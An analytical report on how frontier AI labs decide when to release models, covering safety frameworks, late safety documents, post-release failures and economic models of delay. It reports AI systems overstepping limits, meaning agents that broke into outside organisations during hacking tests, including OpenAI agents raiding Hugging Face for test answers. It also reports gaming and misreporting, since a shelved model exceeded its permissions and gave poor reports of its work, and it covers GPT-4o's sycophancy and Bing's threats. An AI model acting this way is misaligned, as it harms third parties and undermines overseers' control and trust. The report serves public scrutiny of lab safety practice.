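The two assessments disagree about Google and Meta. Google is well ahead in the index, while Meta has a one-point lead for its framework. Meta's document describes specific threats and how they might come about, such as an AI system carrying out an entire break-in to a well-defended company's network without human help. Google's relies more on discretionary wording, such as promising updates "if deemed necessary". Google gets credit in the index for its other practices, including its tests and what it publishes about them. Neither result is wrong, but the tests are more informative for someone who wants to know whether a particular Google model is safe to release.

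### The labs that publish less

Google staged the release of Gemini 4 Argon by user, much as Anthropic does, giving it to vetted security partners 13 days before everyone else. In its index, the Future of Life Institute found no publicly known internal body at Google that could halt a launch independently of the company's executives. The institute credits Google for extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but also asks for measurable thresholds.

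Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth by July. It rewards outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, and its framework had become more detailed. The experts still wanted an independent check that Meta follows the framework, and better treatment of staff who raise concerns. They noted that Meta has a reasonable policy for protecting whistleblowers but also enforces an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

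xAI's framework is lopsided. Stelling and colleagues gave it 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google's, but only 5% for reducing them. The index found something similar in practice: xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release, so a model could exceed one and go on sale anyway. It also found no test results on whether xAI's models could speed up AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

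Amazon is not in the index, and its framework score is the median. It has publicly applied that framework at least once, in July 2025, when it published tests of its model Nova Premier against its thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It concluded that the model was safe to release. Amazon was already selling Nova Premier by then, so customers could read the full argument for the release only afterward.

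DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make their main models available to download. According to the index, neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published a safety framework, and much of the credit they got is due to Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. China requires companies to assess the security of public AI services and register them with the authorities before launch. Those assessments deal largely with forbidden content, and the results don't normally become public. The index found, however, that Alibaba has two safety teams, one for its models and one for the whole company, and that it discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

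DeepSeek's R1 shows why a lack of published safety tests doesn't prove that a lab ran none. The R1 paper, released in January 2025, had no proper safety evaluation, but the revised, peer-reviewed version that Nature published that September included one. DeepSeek may have done some of that work before the release, or all of it later to satisfy the reviewers. Either way, the model's weights had been public for eight months before the evaluation was published.

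Several labs besides Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld a model for fear of misuse. Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023, and Amazon's researchers declined to publish a speech model called BASE TTS in 2024. These were research projects without paying customers, so withholding them meant far less lost revenue than delaying a flagship model would. A lab can also drop a dangerous model without telling anyone, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

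### Why a good framework does not guarantee a careful release

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only the promises labs make about future models in their safety frameworks, so the scores don't measure how carefully a lab decides to release a particular model. A lab could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them so high that no dangerous model would ever reach them, or for hiring an auditor who knew too little to find anything. A lab with a vague framework but excellent testers could score lower, even though it would be more likely to catch a dangerous flaw.

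Frameworks also leave out much of what matters in a release, because they deal mostly with catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because it exceeded its permissions and gave users poor reports of its work. These faults are serious in a product but hard to express as a threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI's caution in that case came more from its judgment and its alignment tests than from the part of its rules that outsiders usually grade.

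A lab can weaken its safety rules while acting more cautiously in practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the graders, went further, saying that companies were now planning to release systems even when it was demonstrably unsafe. Yet within six months OpenAI had shelved a finished model and Anthropic had postponed a training run, though neither was under any obvious obligation to do so. Russell's criticism of the promises is fair, but it was too pessimistic as a prediction of what the two companies would do next.

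The promises still matter because a company that is careful by choice can stop being careful when it is short of money or a rival overtakes it, and without a firm commitment nobody can hold it to its earlier conduct. Frameworks are most useful for holding companies to account when they specify in advance what evidence would stop a release, and Stelling and colleagues found them weakest on this point.

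### Missing and late safety documents

Three releases in the spring and summer of 2025 led to complaints that labs were skipping the documents they had promised. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and other companies had agreed with the White House to publish a safety report for each significant new model more powerful than the existing frontier. xAI had made a similar promise in its own draft framework.

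OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model." That was defensible, because OpenAI launched a more capable model, o3, two days later with a full system card. But a weaker model can still have new faults. Within days, AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1, after further training on insecure computer code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. In May, OpenAI set up a public page of safety results. Its *Deployment safety* hub now carries documents for much smaller releases, including an image generator and October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the company has in effect abandoned the distinction it drew in 2025.

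Google had a weaker excuse for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card. It launched the model on March 25, 2025 as its most capable, and published the card about three weeks later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* mentions that this first card was light on details. Google said the release was experimental, meant to gather feedback, and that it had already tested the model and tried to break its safeguards. But within a week of the launch, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its free chatbot, and a model that millions of people can use is a general release even if the company calls it experimental. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro that November, publishing the model card on launch day.

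xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 with no safety report at all, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. The model card appeared six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues add a more troubling detail. The draft had contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. When xAI published the final framework that August, those limits were gone. xAI might have had a good technical reason to remove them, but a company that removes a limit after its model has passed it needs to explain why. It published a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, on the day of the launch. The index nevertheless lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F between its winter and summer editions.

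Google and xAI both said they had tested their models before release, and the documents may have been late only because the results took time to write up. But the delay meant that customers and outside researchers had to decide how to use the models without the evidence. Publishing the model cards on release day would have let experts point out any obvious gap in the tests three weeks earlier in Google's case and six weeks earlier in xAI's.

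### The promise about ASL-4

The complaint about Anthropic concerned a change to its rules. The company's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would recognize the next level of danger before reaching it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. Obsolete reported that the policy then in force lacked the promised definition of ASL-4.

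Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had changed an ASL from a class of models to a set of safeguards. The company later added that its current policy did state which capabilities would require ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing the next level, and that these were still missing. Anthropic's main policy history page did not mention the change, though a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it.

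Anthropic's release of Opus 4 complied with the rules it had at the time. It had changed those rules beforehand, through a procedure that requires the board's approval. The change probably added little danger, since Anthropic had tested the model and ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections. But it made the promise less valuable, because outsiders who had relied on the 2023 wording learned of the change from a journalist.

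In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic went further and dropped its larger promise not to train or release models without adequate protections, but this time it explained why. The index recommends that Anthropic restore that promise and replace vague thresholds with numerical ones. It also praises Anthropic's framework for being comparatively detailed and for committing the company to outside audits, which would make it harder to change the rules unnoticed.

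### OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model

OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, first in June 2025 and again on July 11, days before the new launch date. Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted by Silicon UK. He said he did not know how long this would take.

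Testing before release is worth more when the lab can't fix every copy of the model afterward, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would cause $10 million of damage a week. If the lab hosts the model and fixes the flaw within two weeks, the expected damage is $1 million. If the weights are public and people misuse copies for 100 weeks, it is $50 million. A month of extra testing with an 80% chance of catching the flaw would prevent $800,000 of expected damage in the first case and $40 million in the second. If the delay costs the lab $10 million, it is worthwhile only for the open-weight model.

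OpenAI released the model on August 5, 25 days after the announcement, in two sizes called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. To test what a malicious user might do after downloading the model, OpenAI had also trained a version of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, without the usual refusals. Even this version did worse than o3, which OpenAI was already selling, and stayed below the "High" level in the company's framework. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did.

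OpenAI publicly delayed the weaker model with no end date, whereas o3 had been one of the main models in complaints that testers were getting only days for their work. The two releases differed in whether OpenAI could correct a mistake afterwards, which explains the different treatment well. A difference in danger can't explain it, since o3 was more capable.

Safety may not have been the only reason OpenAI delayed its open-weight model. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said the team wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis", which suggests quality mattered too. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the same day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI would not have wanted its own model to look disappointing in comparison. But if OpenAI had only wanted better scores, it would not have needed to build a deliberately dangerous version of the model and publish the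 results.

Companies that publish the weights of each new flagship model face this irreversible decision with every release. By the index's grades, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are among those with the least public evidence of how they make it. Their models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so publishing their weights adds less new danger than publishing a leading lab's would. This delay protects the public only if experience with the earlier closed models has shown which dangers to look for, and the developers who follow look for them.

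## Harm after quick releases, and harm before release

The best-known failures after release had little to do with how many weeks a lab spent on testing. In most of them, someone had already raised the problem, or the right test would have shown it in an afternoon.

### Bing, Stable Diffusion and Grok

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to its Bing search chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted and threatened people, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, which largely stopped this behavior. Nobody has shown that the chatbot did anyone lasting harm.

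Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in several countries for months. In November 2022, a user complained on the company's support forum that it was misbehaving. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. Testers could have found this fault by talking to the chatbot for an hour or two, but not through several more months of short conversations.

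Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. The model came with a filter against sexual images, but anyone who downloaded it could remove the filter, and the training data had included pornography. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported on AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum over one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders favoured generators they could run on their own computers, and Stable Diffusion was the best known of these.

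Other developers had foreseen this kind of abuse. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data for its generator, DALL-E 2, and Google had withheld Imagen. Stability AI filtered the data for its second version, which came out three months after the first, but people who preferred the old model kept using it. Delaying the first release by three months might have prevented a good deal of abuse, provided that nobody leaked the unfiltered weights in the meantime.

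xAI's worst failures with its chatbot Grok followed changes that many labs would not count as releasing a model. In July 2025 the company altered the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation on the social network X, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI said the change had been live for 16 hours. It has not said how long it tested the new instructions, but a few provocative messages would probably have exposed the problem. xAI also had a recent warning. In May another change to the instructions had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company had promised to review such changes more strictly.

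At the end of December 2025, X users began using a new Grok image-editing feature to undress people in photographs. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would block such edits of real people. American consumer groups had asked regulators to investigate Grok's "spicy" image mode in August 2025, so xAI had months of warning that it needed to test for this kind of misuse.

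### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case because the company described its own decision. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to seek approval.

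The problem came from the reward signals that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

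A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and three proposed changes would each move a fifth of the total to users' ratings. With any one change, the honest answer still wins by 0.90 to 0.66, so a team that tested each change alone would see no problem. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

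OpenAI then put the combined update through four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- A trial with a small number of ChatGPT users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Experienced staff talked to the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off.

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The test results were good, but a few people were uneasy about the model. OpenAI decided to launch it anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

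Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its investigation of the episode, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's summary of that investigation says the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it because users came back more often.

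OpenAI has not published how long the tests lasted. Another month of the same tests might have strengthened the case for launching, since a longer trial would have measured users' approval more precisely. Under the search model described earlier, these tests had almost no chance per day of exposing the flaw. A test for sycophancy could have exposed it quickly, and researchers had been publishing such tests for more than two years.

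OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly point out that use by millions of people exposed in a weekend a problem that OpenAI's own process had missed, and that the company could undo the change.

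But the rollback removed only the worst version. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less obviously. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders had begun receiving strange emails in March, a month before the update, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Users quickly mocked the absurd flattery of late April, but a milder form could go on for months without attracting much attention, in private conversations with people who welcomed it.

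OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that worked harder but exceeded its permissions, is consistent with that promise. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would announce even subtle updates.

### What the lawsuits allege

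OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic. No court has found that ChatGPT caused a death, although a growing number of families allege that it did. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

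The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims, for people aged 16 to 48, from the plaintiffs' motion, which it warns is partisan. The April update was live for a few days. Adam Raine, the youngest, died two weeks before its release, and the other four died after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their families' claims concern GPT-4o more generally, so these deaths can't be counted as harm from the update. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death.

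The number of deaths also can't show by itself whether ChatGPT contributed to them. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had 500 million regular users with the same average risk, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The transcripts of individual conversations are much better evidence, but the courts haven't yet assessed them.

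IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement when the model was first released in May 2024. Even if they prove this, they will also have to show that the missing tests would probably have found the danger, which would depend on the kind of test. The complaint over the death of Alice Carrier, who was 24, alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months. A test that asks a model one question about suicide and grades the answer would not reproduce such a long interaction. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, two and a half years after Bing's chatbot had failed in them.

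### Cases that the list leaves out

Some of the misuse people feared has not been observed. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2. Before the national elections of 2024, many people feared widespread AI-generated deception. Meta later reported that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major votes. That figure covers only what fact-checkers examined on Meta's platforms, but it is hard to reconcile with the worst predictions.

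A list of quick releases that ended badly cannot show that speed was the cause. Suppose labs make 100 quick releases and 100 slow ones, and ten of each go badly wrong. Someone who collects only the quick releases that failed will find ten examples, even though speed made no difference. A fair comparison would include all 200 releases and the testing time for each, which labs rarely publish.

Some failures are also easier to see than others. Grok's posts appeared on a public social network, where anyone could copy them. Harm in a private conversation may be discovered only when a family reads the transcript. A criminal who gets help from a model has reason to keep quiet, and a lab that finds a problem internally may decide not to publish it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent embarrassing outputs relative to hidden harms, so a lack of reported catastrophes is weaker evidence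 of safety than it seems.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Comparing quick and slow releases also leaves out the most serious incidents of 2026, because they happened before the release decision or independently of it. Four leading labs disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests of hacking ability.

| Lab | When it happened | When it became public | Outside organisations affected |
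|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July | July 21 | Hugging Face and others |
| Anthropic | From April | July 30 | Three |
| Meta | Not published | Early August | One |
| Google | May | September 18 | Three |

OpenAI's case was by far the largest. Its agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11 to get the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop them. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), one internal team noticed agents getting unauthorized internet access in late May, another found related activity on June 27, and an outage caused by the agents set off a security alert on July 5. After the break-in, the company needed a week to work out what had happened. It later conceded that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted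 sooner to prevent AI hack*).

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype that the company had never intended to release, so a longer safety process before release could not have stopped it.

Anthropic began reviewing its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access had been left open by mistake. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In that case an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued even after recognising that the system was real.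 The newest model involved in the incidents stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune after another outlet reported it, and promised a full account. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, notes that these incidents all occurred in internal evaluations rather than in customers' use of the models. Meta had released the model involved the month before it disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

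Google disclosed its three incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, says it told the labs concerned in late July. Google told the affected companies, but the public learned of the incidents about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's model stopped after detecting that it had reached real companies.

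Irregular was also the testing partner in the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and it said the same security issues caused the incidents at different labs. The three companies' announcements are therefore weaker evidence of widespread carelessness than three unrelated failures would be. They do show that several labs relied on the same contractor without checking its work closely enough, and that one tester's mistake can affect much of the industry.

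Longer testing can add to this danger if containment does not improve, because labs often test models with their usual safeguards off, and each extra run is another chance for harm. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Six of its runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 10,000 runs in the same faulty conditions would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one more harmful run. This is only a rough estimate, because the runs were not independent: four of the six repeated the same exercise.

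Outsiders still know too little to say how common such incidents are. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report from May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. They had six days, could examine only part of the period and had no access to the model that ran most of the agents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told the New York Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure because reporting was voluntary (republished in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). California does require reports, but only of incidents it defines as critical.

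### What the labs paused

In response to the break-in, OpenAI slowed its research as well as its releases. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls and reviewed the rest case by case.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced broader measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed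 to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, which is an ongoing demand, unlike a two-week delay.

Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though it had made them more urgent. OpenAI's own framework also called for a pause, because GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. TechSpot also pointed to political pressure, since Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against the labs just over a week earlier. The announcement gave no start date for the pause, so outsiders can't tell which of these came first.

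Anthropic had also paused some work, as it explained two weeks later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic had prepared for its models to misbehave in everyday internal use, but had less closely monitored evaluations, where it deliberately removed the models' safeguards.

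### METR's argument about checks at release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned about this gap in January 2025. It starts from the tests that other industries run before selling a product. Crash-testing a car before sale makes sense because an unsold car in a factory endangers hardly anyone, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody intended. A check on the day before release can't prevent harm that has already happened, and it may never take place if the lab doesn't release the model.

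Cancelling a release is also only a partial remedy. A lab can stop using a dangerous model, but METR points out that somebody could steal the weights as long as they exist. A lab that finishes training and then waits six months for safety reasons keeps ordinary criminals from using the model during that time, but the risks of theft and internal use remain.

METR recommended forecasting a model's abilities before training it, testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and putting more effort into security and monitoring. The events of 2026 support METR's view of when harm can occur, but they complicate its advice about testing, because the models did damage during tests meant to measure their dangerous abilities. Testing earlier would only have moved the danger earlier unless the labs had also improved containment. The advice about monitoring has held up better. METR also considers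 testing before release necessary to guard against misuse by outsiders.

METR also objected to secrecy, because developing a model in private exposes people to risks they don't know about and haven't agreed to. A long delay without disclosure makes this worse, since the public's knowledge falls further behind what the company can do. So anyone who wants labs to wait longer should also want them to disclose more while they wait.

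METR acknowledges that secrecy has some value, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of. But a lab can describe a danger without revealing how to exploit it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) did this for Astra, disclosing the model's possible hacking abilities on August 7, the day after the company reached its conclusion and nearly a month before release. The public received no such notice about the persistent prototype, and learned that it existed only after it had helped to break into another company.

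## Weighing the cost of waiting against the harm avoided

A lab that delays a release gives up a fairly certain benefit for a chance of preventing harm. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large the harm would be, how likely the extra time is to prevent it, and how much of it the lab could still stop after release.

### The break-even rule

Let b be the benefit people lose in each week of waiting, t the number of weeks, H the size of a possible harm, and p the chance that the extra time prevents it. Waiting is worthwhile when

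pH > bt,

or in other words when p is greater than bt/H.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model would bring $200 million of benefits a week and might have a flaw that would do $10 billion of damage. Waiting four weeks would cost $800 million, so the delay breaks even if it has an 8% chance of preventing the damage.

The 8% threshold applies to p, the chance that the flaw exists and that the lab finds and fixes it in the time available, not to the chance that the model is dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that the flaw exists and four weeks of work would catch it half the time, p is 10% and the lab should wait. If the work would catch it only a quarter of the time, p is 5% and the lab should release the model.

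The rule compares four weeks of testing with none, but the lab also has to decide how long to test. Suppose again that the flaw has a 20% chance of existing, and that each week of testing has a 25% chance of catching it if earlier weeks have not.

| Week | Chance that this week's work prevents the harm | Expected harm prevented | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | $500 million | $200 million |
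| 2 | 3.8% | $375 million | $200 million |
| 3 | 2.8% | $281 million | $200 million |
| 4 | 2.1% | $211 million | $200 million |
| 5 | 1.6% | $158 million | $200 million |

A lab that has to fix the length of the delay in advance should choose four weeks. A nine-week delay would still pass the basic rule, since it would cost $1.8 billion and prevent $1.85 billion of expected harm. But the last five weeks would cost $1 billion and prevent less than $500 million of expected harm.

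If the flaw is so well hidden that a week of testing has only a 1% chance of catching it, the first week prevents $20 million of expected harm, which is too little to justify waiting. The danger is as large as before, so the lab would do better to limit who can use the model or monitor how they use it instead.

### When a lab can undo a release

Now suppose the lab hosts the model and could withdraw it after a tenth of the damage had occurred. Releasing too early would then cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the break-even chance of preventing the harm would rise from 8% to 80%. If the lab published the weights, it couldn't withdraw the model, so the break-even chance would stay at 8%. A 10% chance of preventing the harm would therefore justify delaying the open-weight version but not the hosted one.

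Four more weeks of testing will almost never have an 80% chance of preventing a particular disaster, so under the rule a lab should nearly always release a model whose harm it can stop that early. But a lab can only stop the harm if it notices it, traces it to the model and is willing to cut off paying customers. Milder flattery in GPT-4o had gone unchecked for weeks before OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update. If the lab in the example stopped the harm only after half the damage was done, the break-even chance would be 16%. Better monitoring after release can therefore partly replace a longer delay before it.

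Withdrawing a model also can't stop an outbreak that the model has already helped someone start. For that kind of harm, the break-even chance is 8% even if the weights never leave the lab's computers.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts everyone's gains and losses, but the lab decides based on its own. Suppose the lab would receive half of the $200 million a week, and would bear $1 billion of the $10 billion damage through lawsuits and lost customers. A four-week delay would cost it $400 million, so the delay would need a 40% chance of preventing the harm for the lab to break even. With a 10% chance, the delay is worth it for society, but the lab should expect to lose money on it.

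Some users also lose much more than others when a release is delayed, and a total in dollars doesn't show this difference. A programmer who waits a month for a slightly better assistant loses little, while a small charity that can't afford security staff might have its donors' records stolen by a hacker the new model would have helped keep out.

If a rival's model can replace the delayed one, waiting costs less but also prevents less harm. Customers who can switch to something nearly as good might lose only $50 million a week. But criminals can switch too, so waiting might prevent only $2 billion of the damage. The break-even chance is then 10%, close to the original figure. People who argue that delay is pointless because someone else will release a similar model often ignore the lower cost of waiting.

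The rule is hardest to apply to catastrophes. If the harm were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a four-week delay would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by eight in a million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a month's testing that precisely, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess.

Labs can also improve safety without waiting. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The lab can move computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without delaying any new capability. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months of very fast progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from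 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as the consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts. But they suggest that a lab worried about losing its lead could still do more safety research by serving its customers less.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far p has been a fixed number, but people's estimates of a danger change as they learn more. Economists disagree about whether people learn faster by waiting or by using the technology.

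Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, made the case for going slowly. They imagine a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might bring a disaster. Their result depends mainly on these assumptions:

- People become more confident as time passes without a disaster, however many sectors are using the technology.
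- After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back.
- The damage grows with the technology's abilities.

In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first, and the others as confidence grows. If the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, full adoption takes about 40 years.

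If the technology raises growth by 1.8 percentage points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption here because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters little to someone who expects the benefits to keep growing for a very long time. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth favours faster adoption.

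In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore damage to other people. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, since a use such as AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for a social network but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring the most dangerous ones until later. Anthropic's blocks on risky biology work in Fable do something similar on a small scale.

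*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) replaces the first assumption with one that people discover a harm only by using the technology. Its model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have it.

The table applies his set-up to invented numbers. Full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

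| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period use if use teaches nothing | If use teaches, and people can stop later | If use teaches, but people can't cut back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 26% | None | Full | 47% |
| 30% | None | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None | None |

If the chance of harm is 30%, full use in the first period loses 0.2 on average (a benefit of 1 minus 30% of 4). But there is also a 70% chance that people learn the technology is safe and keep benefiting from it, and that chance is worth 0.63. If people can stop when they find a harm, the knowledge is worth more than the expected loss in the first period. This is the economic argument for iterative deployment. If they can't stop, the argument fails at 30%, and at 20% even an optimist should hold back about a third of the use.

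Gans suggests that tests before sale reveal harms well for drugs and buildings, because these behave much the same in a test as in the world. Such tests work less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. For example, chatbots might discourage students by making their essays hard to grade, but also give them a personal tutor, and no short test would show which effect is larger.

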